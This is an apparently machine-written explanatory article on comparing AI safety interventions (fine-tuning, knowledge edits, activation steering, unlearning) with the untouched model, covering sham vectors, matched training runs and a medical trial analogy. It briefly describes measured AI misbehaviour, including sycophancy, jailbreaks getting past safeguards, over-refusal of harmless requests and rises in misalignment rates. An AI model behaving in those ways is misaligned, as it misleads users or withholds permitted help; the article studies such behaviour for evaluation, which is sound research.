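# Comparing AI safety interventions with doing nothing

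## What does it mean to compare a safety intervention with doing nothing?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it produces depends on billions of numbers, its weights, which its developers set by training. A safety intervention is a change that someone makes to such a model so that it will behave better, for instance by stating fewer falsehoods or giving no help with weapons. To find out whether the change helped, somebody has to run the same test twice, once on the model with the change and once on the model without it. The second result is the no-op baseline ("no-op" is programmers' shorthand for an instruction that does nothing). The model that produces it, exactly as it was before the intervention, is the untouched model. The effect of the intervention is then a subtraction:

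effect = score of the changed model − score of the untouched model

When a higher score is better, a positive effect means the intervention did better than doing nothing, and a negative effect means it did worse. When a lower score is better, as with the share of answers that contain a false claim, the reverse is true.

An intervention has many effects because a model does many things. The target effect is the change, compared with the untouched model, in the behaviour the intervention was meant to change. Any other change from the untouched model is a side effect, good or bad. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse more often. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, usually because the request looks dangerous. The target effect is the rise in the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. Side effects might include worse arithmetic or refusals of harmless questions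 about cleaning products. The developer may also want the model to keep refusing when given a jailbreak, which *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes as a carefully written prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and draws out prohibited content.

Most of these measurements come from benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. The report, which more than 100 experts guided, also warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. So an effect here always means an effect on a particular test, and a side effect that no test covers goes unseen.

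### Four ways of changing a model

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make the model's behaviour safer. The developer collects prompts together with the responses the model ought to give, and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns those responses a low probability. The developer then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Here θ is the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This process repeats, often thousands of times. In a common variant, human raters compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the original model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov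 and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt language models, notes that full fine-tuning is prone to "catastrophic forgetting", which means forgetting abilities that the new examples do not exercise. The untouched model here is the copy of the weights saved before the extra training began.

A knowledge edit is much narrower. It directly changes a small part of the weights and is meant to alter one fact or behaviour. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for such edits, writes a fact as a triplet, such as "Rome", "is located in", "Italy". The editor looks for new weights θ′ that encode the chosen triplet and leave everything else the model knows unchanged. One well-known method, ROME, treats part of a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. As *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises it, ROME installs a single association with a rank-one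 update, which adds the product of one column of numbers and one row to a weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, but 8,192 numbers specify the whole update. A successor, MEMIT, spreads related updates over several layers.

Researchers who edit models have traditionally checked whether the edit works on the original prompt (reliability), whether it still works when the prompt is paraphrased (generalisation) and whether unrelated answers stay the same (locality). The first two checks measure the intended effect, and the third measures side effects. The size of the edit matters for locality. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which larger weight updates were associated with more damage to the model, up to complete collapse.

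Steering leaves the weights alone. While a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The researcher adds a fixed direction v, the steering vector, to the activations h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength of the intervention, and its sign sets the direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studies contrastive activation addition, which derives v from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. The researcher records the activations for both answers, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over all the pairs. At α = 0 the formula gives h′ = h, so the no-op is one possible value of α. Raj accordingly defines the behavioural effect at strength α as the score at α minus the score at zero, and includes zero among the strengths that the selection procedure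 may choose.

That last provision matters in practice. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that operate software tools, the selection rule returned a strength of zero for two models when the aim was to suppress certain actions, because neither model had taken any such action in 340 unsteered responses. In other cases, steering does better than doing nothing. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) plots a small model's accuracy on commonsense questions and school mathematics at strengths from 0 to 0.5. The steered model beat the unsteered one on both tests over a broad range of strengths, though accuracy had begun to fall again by 0.5. Because the curve includes zero, a reader can see how much accuracy steering added and where that gain began to shrink.

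Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge, such as private data or information useful for making weapons. The data whose influence should go is the forget set, and the data whose influence should stay is the retain set. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which for a piece of text is L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the sum over tokens of how improbable the model found each one given those before it. The plainest form of unlearning runs this backwards and raises the loss on the forget set. According to Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey of the field, that procedure is notoriously unstable in large models and often damages unrelated abilities. Later methods therefore hold the loss down on the retain set at the same time, in the simplest case by minimising

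−L(forget set) + λ·L(retain set)

where λ sets how much weight preservation gets. Doing nothing has an odd standing here, since the untouched model keeps everything in the retain set and forgets nothing in the forget set. It cannot win on the target effect. It is still the natural yardstick for the price, and Lizzo and Heck use it that way: they divide each method's score for retained abilities by that of the base model, so that 1.0 means the abilities came through intact.

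Developers can also put safety instructions in front of the user's message. This changes only the model's input, so deleting the instructions restores its original behavior.

### How a table without the untouched model can mislead

Suppose a team has a new method for making a model more truthful and compares it with an established one. The figures below are invented. Each test has 1,000 questions, and the numbers in brackets are effects relative to the untouched model.

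| Model (invented example) | Truthful answers | General-knowledge answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 670 | 710 |
| Rival method | 580 (−90) | 640 (−70) |
| New method | 630 (−40) | 690 (−20) |

Without the first row and the brackets, the table would still be accurate, but it would show only that the new method gives 50 more truthful answers than its rival and 50 more correct answers on general knowledge. A developer who took these differences for improvements and adopted the method would get 40 fewer truthful answers per 1,000 than with no intervention, even though the method is meant to increase truthfulness.

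Let S₀ be the score with no intervention, S₁ the score with the rival method, and S₂ the score with the new method. The difference between the two methods' effects is (S₂ − S₀) − (S₁ − S₀) = S₂ − S₁. Because S₀ cancels, comparing the methods with each other ranks them correctly but cannot show whether either effect is positive, and adding more rivals would not help.

The rival method may have been chosen because it beat doing nothing on another model or at another intervention strength, but it may not do so on this model and this test. Adding a row for doing nothing to the results table would show whether it does. Ostermann and colleagues observe that work on steering, at least, mostly compares steering methods with one another or with prompting. They ask for shared benchmarks with metrics for "both target effects and unintended side effects".

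The two-row table is sometimes the right one. If a court orders a company to remove someone's data from a model, the company can no longer leave the model alone and needs to know which method does the least damage. With most safety interventions, though, the developer is free to leave the model as it is, so the first row is the one that matters for the decision.

### A precedent from medicine

In one well-documented case from medicine, an intervention achieved its immediate aim but did harm. People often develop extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The physician John Hampton recalled in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, a resource on the history of fair tests in medicine, that it seemed obvious such drugs would prevent early deaths.

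The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the United States from 1987. According to the trial description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients first took the drugs openly, and only those whose irregular beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Every participant in the main trial had therefore already shown the target effect, and the remaining question was whether it did them any good.

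It did not. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) records 56 deaths among 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months, against 22 among 725 on placebo. The death rates were 7.7% and 3.0%, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial and concluded that patients of this kind should not take either drug, even though both might well suppress the irregular beats at first. The final analysis, as summarised in Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, also stopped early because more patients were dying on the drug.

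A trial of encainide against flecainide with no placebo group could have ranked the two drugs without revealing any of this. But a placebo group is not enough by itself. Around 1980, Hampton's own team had run a placebo-controlled trial of a related drug, lorcainide. The drug reduced serious irregular rhythms, as the team had hoped, but nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. The team put the difference down to chance, partly because they had not named death in advance as an outcome of the trial. Under the rules of the time, they were to treat such surprises as hypotheses for later study. Several journals rejected the paper, and it appeared only in 1993. The deaths were a warning, but the trial was too small to settle whether lorcainide had caused them, and the team was looking at heart rhythms.

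Safety interventions on models carry the same risk. Refusal rate is a proxy for safety, much as heart rhythm was a proxy for survival, and a method can improve the refusal rate without making the model safer. The analogy is a reason to measure more than the target effect, but not a reason to think that safety interventions usually do harm.

### Why the comparison is cheap for models

People who test models have a large advantage over cardiologists because they can put the same model in both groups. No patient can take both the drug and the placebo over the same ten months, so the investigators needed about 1,500 patients, random assignment and a long wait. A tester can keep a copy of the original weights, set α to zero, or delete the safety instructions, and then run both versions on the same prompts. This takes one extra run of the test, and the untouched model's results can be reused for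 every method that starts from that model.

Using the same prompts for both versions also makes the estimate more precise. Some questions are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and subtracting one result from the other, question by question, removes much of that shared variation. In the invented table, the new method gave 40 fewer truthful answers in 1,000. If the team had tested the two versions on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference would have been about 4.2 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a 4-point loss from no loss. If both versions had instead answered the same 1,000 questions, with 70 answers going from truthful to untruthful and 30 going the other way, the margin would have been about 1.9 points, narrow enough to show a clear loss. Raj uses this paired approach, computing each example's change from the unsteered model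 and resampling those changes 10,000 times to get confidence intervals.

The paired results also show the 70 answers that got worse, which the average hides. The share of answers that get worse is the harm rate. Comparing against the untouched model cannot show why a change had its effect. To find out, researchers use other comparisons, such as a sham intervention (for example, adding a random vector of the same size) or, in unlearning, a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

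Many models generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester comparing a model with its untouched version therefore has to switch the randomness off or repeat the runs. The comparison is also easy only for someone who has that version. A company that fine-tunes its own model will normally have kept a copy from before the fine-tuning, but an outsider who can reach only the finished product usually has no such copy.

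## Which comparison models does a fair test need?

Comparing only with the untouched model cannot show which part of an intervention changed the behaviour. Fine-tuning on refusals, for example, also gives the model thousands of extra training steps, which might have changed its behaviour whatever the examples contained. Similarly, adding any vector of the same size as a steering vector might have had some effect. Five comparisons, including the one with the untouched model, cover most claims about a safety intervention.

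| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Untouched model | Did anything change? |
| Matched training run without the intervention | Was it the intervention or the extra training? |
| Retrained reference | How close is the result to the ideal? |
| Simple alternative, such as a prompt | Was the intervention needed? |
| Sham intervention | Was it the content or the disturbance? |

The FDA, the US drug regulator, has a similar list for medical trials. Its guidance distinguishes control groups that receive no treatment, a placebo, a different dose or another active drug, as well as external controls, such as past patients. Few studies of language models need all five comparisons. A developer who only wants to know whether to release the changed model needs just the untouched one, but a researcher who says that a steering vector works because it represents honesty also needs a sham.

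### The untouched model and its stand-ins

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that correct themselves partway through an answer while someone is steering them. Since models might do this anyway, the researchers repeated the experiment with steering switched off, in about 2,500 trials per model. The models did not correct themselves, and their first attempts scored 90.9 out of 100 on average. This no-op baseline alone shows that steering caused the self-correction, but it cannot show whether steering in a meaningless direction would have caused it too.

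The previous public release is easy to get, but it is a poor substitute for the untouched model. A new release usually differs from the old one in its training data and instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) as well as in any safety work, so comparing the two counts the effects of all those differences as effects of the intervention. Medical studies that compare new patients with past ones, known as historical controls, have the same weakness because the past patients also had different doctors.

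A model can be a poor stand-in for another even when their benchmark scores are similar. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a small model partway through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety material. They then gave all six the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing. Afterwards, the web-text and safety-text copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability.

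The team then trained every copy on the same helpfulness preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. If a developer had applied a new training method to the safety-text copy and compared the result with the web-text copy after ordinary training, they would have credited the method with eight points of refusal that came from pretraining.

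The raw pretrained model is a worse stand-in. In this experiment, instruction tuning taught the models to refuse, and the web-text copy refused about 90% of harmful requests afterwards. DPO then lowered that to about 57%. Anyone who compared the finished model with the raw pretrained one would probably conclude that training had made it refuse more, and miss that DPO had removed a third of its refusals.

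Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) avoided this mistake in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. They tested 14 models that other teams had released after applying a defence, and compared each with the same model before the defence. For the four models that had undergone unlearning to protect privacy, they used a copy of Llama 2 already fine-tuned on questions about news articles, because the unlearning had been applied to that copy rather than to Llama 2 itself.

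### Matched training runs

A matched run repeats the training without the safety content and keeps as much else as possible the same. Lu and colleagues have unusually clear figures for what a matched run adds, because they also ran the whole procedure with no extra pretraining.

| Extra pretraining before the shared stages | Refusal lost during DPO (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Web text | 32.2 |
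| Safety text | 24.0 |

Refusal differs by 13.8 points between the top and bottom rows, and the content of the safety text accounts for 8.2 of those points. The other 5.6, about 40% of the safety text's apparent benefit, came from adding more text of any kind, since ordinary web text preserved that much too. Mathematical text and a differently filtered set of web pages protected refusal no better than the ordinary web text did, which supports the view that the content mattered.

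The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on capability tests. Classifier scores for the harmfulness of its outputs differed at most weakly from the web-text copy's. The protection nearly vanished when the same 500 million tokens came after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, so it may be of little use to developers of large models.

Researchers can also use matched runs to explain side effects. Meng and colleagues picked four cases in which a defence against one risk had increased another, and asked whether any fine-tuning would have done the same. They trained the starting models on school mathematics problems with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the defence. "Misuse" below is the share of harmful instructions that the model did not refuse, and "privacy disagreement" is how far its judgements about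 privacy differed from people's. The figures are relative changes from the untouched model.

| Defence and model | Risk that rose | With the defence | With mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy unlearning (NPO), Llama 3.2 1B | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Bias reduction (Unbias), Llama 3.2 1B | Privacy disagreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Bias reduction (Unbias), Llama 3.1 8B | Privacy disagreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
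| Bias reduction (Task Vector), Gemma 2 2B | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In two cases the extra training alone lowered the risk, so it cannot explain the rise seen with the defence. In the other two it raised the risk by around a third as much as the defence did. The team chose these cases because the defence had made things worse, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. Mathematics problems also differ from the defence data in format, not only in safety content. Still, the results make it unlikely that extra training alone caused the side effects.

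Comparison runs can be matched more closely to the method being tested. *ASCENT* (2026), which proposes a new fine-tuning method, gave its comparison runs the same harmful examples, safety judge and number of safety-gradient calculations as the method. Those runs already made the model much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, so part of the method's gain came from repeated safety training rather than from its new component. A matched run can also change a model's behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), one control model, trained on secure code, shifted towards misaligned behaviour by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090.

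Matched runs take the most compute when the intervention is part of pretraining, because each comparison requires training another model from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained this way on different mixtures of text. The misalignment rate was 0.447 for a model trained on the unfiltered mixture, 0.092 when the mixture had extra text about well-behaved AI, and 0.508 when it had extra text about misbehaving AI. The last model is a useful control because it shows that not all added text about AI lowers the rate.

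In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the interventions began. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, turned the most harmful ones into requests followed by refusals, and, in one version of the experiment, marked harmful text with a special tag. One model was trained on this material from the start. Others were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, before the interventions began. The baseline model was trained only on safe text throughout.

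That baseline already includes a safety intervention that other groups have proposed, removing harmful text from the training data. A model with no intervention would be trained on the ordinary mixture, including the harmful passages, but the comparison doesn't include one. The experiment can therefore show whether rewriting and refusals do better than filtering, but not whether any of them does better than leaving the data alone.

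The interventions did well on safety compared with filtering. With ordinary sampling, the models that received them after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the filtered baseline was the least safe. The same pattern held after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, and starting at 20% did best in that test. However, starting at the beginning of pretraining was safest with a cautious decoding method that drafts several continuations and discards those likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. Against automatically generated jailbreaks, starting at 20% or 60% helped with the cautious method, but timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

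The baseline averaged 36.1% over seven capability tests, compared with 37.2% for the model with interventions from the start, 36.7% for a start at 20% and 35.6% for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues conclude that the interventions do not meaningfully reduce capability and that early ones may help slightly. The first conclusion seems fair for models of this size, though the tests were weak. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options would score 20%, all four models scored between 19.7% and 22.9%, so there was hardly any ability to lose. More than four fifths of the gain from intervening from the start comes from one general-knowledge quiz, TriviaQA, where the score was 12.7% against the baseline's 6.0%.

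The team also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. With ordinary sampling, the models that received the interventions early complied with slightly more harmless requests than the others. They refused somewhat more with the cautious decoding method, but the answers they gave were more often helpful.

Another problem with the matching is that a later start also means less training on the modified mixture. A model that starts the interventions at the beginning trains on this mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% does so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which they take as evidence that timing matters by itself. This shows that more is not always safer, but a moderate amount could still work best whenever it comes.

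Lu and colleagues ran a smaller version of the control this question calls for. They trained two copies of their model on the same safety text and the same web text, in opposite orders. On one set of unsafe requests, refusal fell by 34.8 points during DPO for the copy trained on the safety text last, and by 50.7 points for the copy trained on it first. Training on the safety text last also led to a smaller drop on the other two sets. Both copies were trained on the same tokens, so only the order can explain the difference.

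### The ideal result and the cheap alternative

For unlearning, the untouched model shows where the process started, and a retrained reference shows where it should end. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines this reference formally. If A is the training procedure and D_r is the retain set, the reference has the weights

θ_retr = A(D_r)

so it is the model that the same procedure would have produced had the forget set never existed. Without it, a tester cannot know what score to aim for. Take an invented quiz with four options per question about a person whose data a company must remove. The untouched model gets 90% right. One unlearned model gets 25% and another gets 2%. The second looks more thorough, but a model that had never seen the data would guess, and would get about 25%. A score of 2% means that the model is avoiding the right answers, which requires some trace of them.

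The same reasoning applies to abilities. *Position* (2026) argues that unlearning should not suppress an ability the retrained reference has, and that if the reference lacks an ability, its survival after unlearning is a sign that the data still has some influence. Retraining a large model from scratch is often too expensive, in which case the paper asks researchers to use the best substitute they can and state what it is. How to measure closeness to the reference is in dispute, since Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found that most of their usable unlearned models moved closer to it in test scores but farther from it in their activations.

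A fair test should also compare a steering vector with a prompt. Most behaviours that people try to produce with steering vectors can also be requested in words, and a prompt is easy to write or remove. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes prompting as a baseline for this reason. For instance, to make a model bring programming into its answers, the researchers put a sentence asking for that before the user's question, which might be about how to bake a cake. If the sentence works as well as the vector, there is little reason to modify the model's activations. The comparison should cover side effects as well as the target effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that steering methods that beat prompting on existing benchmarks do not always keep their lead once side effects count.

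### Sham interventions

For steering, the usual sham is a random vector of the same length as the real one. If the real vector changes the behaviour more, researchers often conclude that it works because of the concept it represents. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined whether that conclusion is justified. They used contrastive activation addition to build a vector against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. They then measured how far the vector moved Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 two-choice questions.

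Their first step was to make the real and sham vectors equally disruptive. Equal length does not achieve this, because a model may be very sensitive to a push in one direction and almost indifferent to a push in another. The team instead ran the model on neutral prompts that had nothing to do with sycophancy, with and without each vector, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved:

κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(p_unsteered ‖ p_steered)

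KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For a small push of strength c along a direction v, κ is roughly ½c²·vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's output is in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so the team adjusted c for each vector until κ lay between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at the sycophancy scores, so that they could not tune the strength in favour of any vector.

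Next they built three families of sham vectors, called null directions, with 320 members each. Isotropic directions are random and can point anywhere. The second family is also random, but confined to the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most. Sign-randomised directions come from the same pairs of answers as the real vector. For each pair, the team randomly chose whether to subtract the sycophantic answer's activations from the honest one's or the other way round, then averaged the results. Because this method scrambles only the labels, they had expected this family to be the hardest of the three to beat.

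The real vector moved the score by 4.23. The cosine in the table measures how closely a sham vector's direction matches the real vector's. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Shams with at least the real vector's effect | Adjusted p-value | Shams with cosine of 0.5 or more |
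|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The team had fixed a significance threshold of 0.01 before seeing the results. By that threshold, the steering vector's average effect beat those of both kinds of random direction but not those of the sign-randomised ones. The p-value for the sign-randomised comparison was (1 + 4)/(1 + 320) = 0.016, which narrowly missed the team's threshold but would have passed the more common one of 0.05.

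The last column helps explain the miss. A quarter of the sign-randomised shams pointed largely the same way as the vector they were meant to control for, and the four that matched or beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Suppose, in the extreme case, that every pair of answers gave the same difference, d. After the coin tosses, the average would be d multiplied by some fraction, positive or negative. The adjustment for equal disruption would then scale it back up, and the "sham" would be either the real vector or its exact reverse. Real pairs are less uniform, but they share enough for much of the direction to remain. Luo and colleagues also show that adding more pairs does not automatically remove the overlap.

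The overlap does not invalidate the p-value, which depends on a separate assumption called exchangeability. This means that if the concept made no difference, either order of subtraction within a pair would have been equally likely. A sham can satisfy this assumption and still resemble the real vector. But the overlap does limit the interpretation, because if the real vector fails to beat near-copies, that is weak evidence that it lacks the intended content.

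Beating isotropic directions is also weaker evidence than it may seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any given vector, so this test only shows that the steering vector does better than directions almost unrelated to it. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect. The sign clearly mattered, since reversing the vector moved the score by −3.90, but many directions would have worked nearly as well. These measurements cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

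The isotropic shams also moved the sycophancy score, by an average of 1.12 compared with no steering, or about a quarter of the real vector's effect. A researcher who treated them as equivalent to doing nothing would have understated the effect of steering.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in story writing. They steered OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, towards more or fewer social events, which are events that change the relations between characters. At each steering strength, they generated 100 stories with the steering vector, 100 with its reverse, 100 with a random direction at right angles to it and 100 with no steering, using matching random seeds. Compared with no steering, the random direction reduced the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 11.2) and by 7.8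 points at strength 32 (2.7 to 12.9).

So the choice of baseline changes the result. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Strength | Towards social events, against no steering | Towards social events, against random direction | Away from social events, against no steering | Away from social events, against random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +3.6 | +6.7 | −13.7 | −10.6 |
| 16 | +17.1 | +23.7 | −24.4 | −17.8 |
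| 32 | +26.1 | +33.9 | −32.7 | −24.9 |

Comparison with the random direction makes steering towards social events look stronger than it was and steering away from them look weaker. At strength 8, the rise of 6.7 points over the random direction is statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.006), but the rise of 3.6 points over no steering is not (p = 0.15). Without the unsteered model for comparison, the team would have reported that steering at this strength increased social events.

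Jung and colleagues used a single random direction and caution that it cannot represent all of them. Random directions do vary a great deal. *GEMS* (2026) reports 18 tests with random vectors, in which the share of cases that shifted in the positive direction ranged from 10% to 76%. In other experiments, random directions have almost no effect. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) pushed a model from English towards Chinese. The real vector raised the proportion of Chinese characters in the output from zero to 0.994, while random vectors of the same length raised it only to 0.027. In the late layers of a second model, though, random vectors did cause some drift between languages.

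*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models defer to cited sources, tested several shams alongside the unsteered model. Random directions stayed within one or two points of the result at zero strength. Without that result, the researchers could not have known that the random directions were close to neutral in this case. They also rebuilt their vector from shuffled labels, and then from a placebo that replaced the misleading note with a plain factual one of the same length. The shuffled version had no effect beyond baseline, and the placebo version changed at most 2.9% of answers.

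A sham therefore cannot replace the no-op baseline. The effect of steering splits into two parts:

steered − untouched = (steered − sham) + (sham − untouched)

A study with only a sham measures the difference between the vector and the sham. If the disturbance itself does harm, the sham model does worse than the unmodified one, and a vector can beat its sham while leaving the model worse than before.

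In a follow-up, Luo and colleagues found problems with their own steering vectors by comparing them directly with no steering. They tested the vectors on 64 new facts in two models and scored the answers in two ways. Each fact appeared once with a user who had it wrong and once with a user who had it right. The vectors raised the score for correcting mistaken users in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, they also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the models had become more inclined to disagree with anyone. In the fourth, the score did not fall for users who were right, but the model corrected 50 of the 64 mistaken users, one fewer than without steering.

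## How often is the untouched model included in the comparison?

Luo and colleagues found the flaw in their steering vectors because they could compare their results with the unsteered model's scores. Whether readers of other studies can do the same depends on what the researchers include in their results tables, which fall into four levels.

| Level | What the table gives for the untouched model | What a reader can work out |
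|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Which method did better than which |
| 2 | Its score on the target behaviour | Whether the intervention had its intended effect |
| 3 | Its scores on the target behaviour and on others | What the intervention cost |
| 4 | The same, with margins of error and a rule for rejecting the intervention | Whether to use the intervention |

The levels apply to individual tables rather than whole papers, since one paper may have tables at several levels. None of the reviews discussed below counts how many papers on steering, editing, unlearning or safety training reach each level, and they don't give enough information to estimate a percentage.

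### A table at each level

Sam and colleagues' capability scores are at level 1, because their baseline model had itself received a safety intervention, filtering.

Some comparisons include the untouched model on one measure but not on another. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, compares two unlearning methods, ReGLU and VILA, on WMDP, a set of questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The model got 35.1% right after ReGLU and 38.1% after VILA, and every version kept at least 95% of the untouched model's general-knowledge score. The WMDP figures have no such baseline, so they show that ReGLU lowered the score further than VILA did, but not how far either lowered it.

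Srivastav's comparison for steering a model from English to Chinese is at level 2. It compares the share of Chinese characters in the output with and without steering, which shows whether the vector worked. But fluent Chinese and random Chinese characters would both score close to 1, so this measure cannot show whether the output still made sense.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* presents a test suite called SteerScope. The paper's level 3 table lists each method's target effect next to its effects on relevance and fluency, all relative to the unsteered model. One simple method, for example, raised expression of the target concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. The table has no margins of error, so readers cannot tell which of the smaller differences between methods are real.

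Raj's steering study has both ingredients of level 4 for the target behaviour, confidence intervals and the option of choosing zero strength. In unlearning, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, come close. They compare each unlearned model with the original on the text to be forgotten, on related text that the model should keep, and on general text. For each weight θᵢ, they measure how sensitive the model's loss L is to that weight:

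Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

They then report how far the whole list of sensitivities moved:

shift = ‖F(original) − F(unlearned)‖ / ‖F(original)‖ × 100%

These are their results for three methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Text to forget | Related text to keep | General text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.41 | No-op |
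| RMU | 7.05 ± 0.32 | 6.04 ± 1.19 | 0.24 ± 0.17 | Partially localised |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43 ± 0.18 | 6.62 ± 1.11 | 0.50 ± 1.06 | Collateral dominant |

The classes follow fixed rules. A method is classed as "no-op" if all three shifts were below 1.5%. This label is unrelated to the study's no-op baseline, which is the original model. A method is "globally destructive" if general text shifted at least three quarters as much as the text to forget or the related text, whichever shifted more. Otherwise, the class depends on whether the text to forget shifted more than the related text.

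The rules do not account for the margins of error. RMU gets the better label because 7.05 is larger than 6.04, and Adaptive-RMU gets the worse one because 6.43 is smaller than 6.62, but in both rows the two intervals overlap. The intervals also come from three random subsets of 200 texts, so they do not include variation between unlearning runs. The "no-op" label can also miss side effects. After Obliviate, the model's perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 1.7 times the original's.

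Ataee and Triantafillou offer their classes as a diagnosis to set beside behavioural tests, not as a rule for accepting or rejecting a method. Xu and colleagues do propose such a rule. An unlearned model passes only if

V ≤ ε, Q ≥ η and D ≤ κ

where V is the remaining influence of the target, Q is the score for retained abilities, and D is the amount of change in behaviour that should have stayed the same. The tester fixes the three thresholds, and decides how to treat uncertainty, before judging the results. All three conditions must hold for every route to the information, every kind of attack and every point in time that the tester has declared. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported.

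This is the right form for a level 4 rule, but it can still allow a large loss. If the untouched model scores 71% on retained abilities and the tester sets η at 60%, an unlearned model could lose 11 points and still meet the condition on Q. Setting η a fixed distance below the untouched model's score would prevent this.

### What reviewers have counted

Four recent reviews cover related questions, but none reports how often the untouched model is included in the comparison. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for five reporting practices. Only the three papers on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures) and the one on robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the four papers on training from human feedback, the closest in the sample to safety fine-tuning, reported any. Nine of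 the ten papers discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

This was a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, calls the figures indicative, and did not record whether the papers included an untouched model. With none out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from zero to

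z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/13.84 = 27.8%

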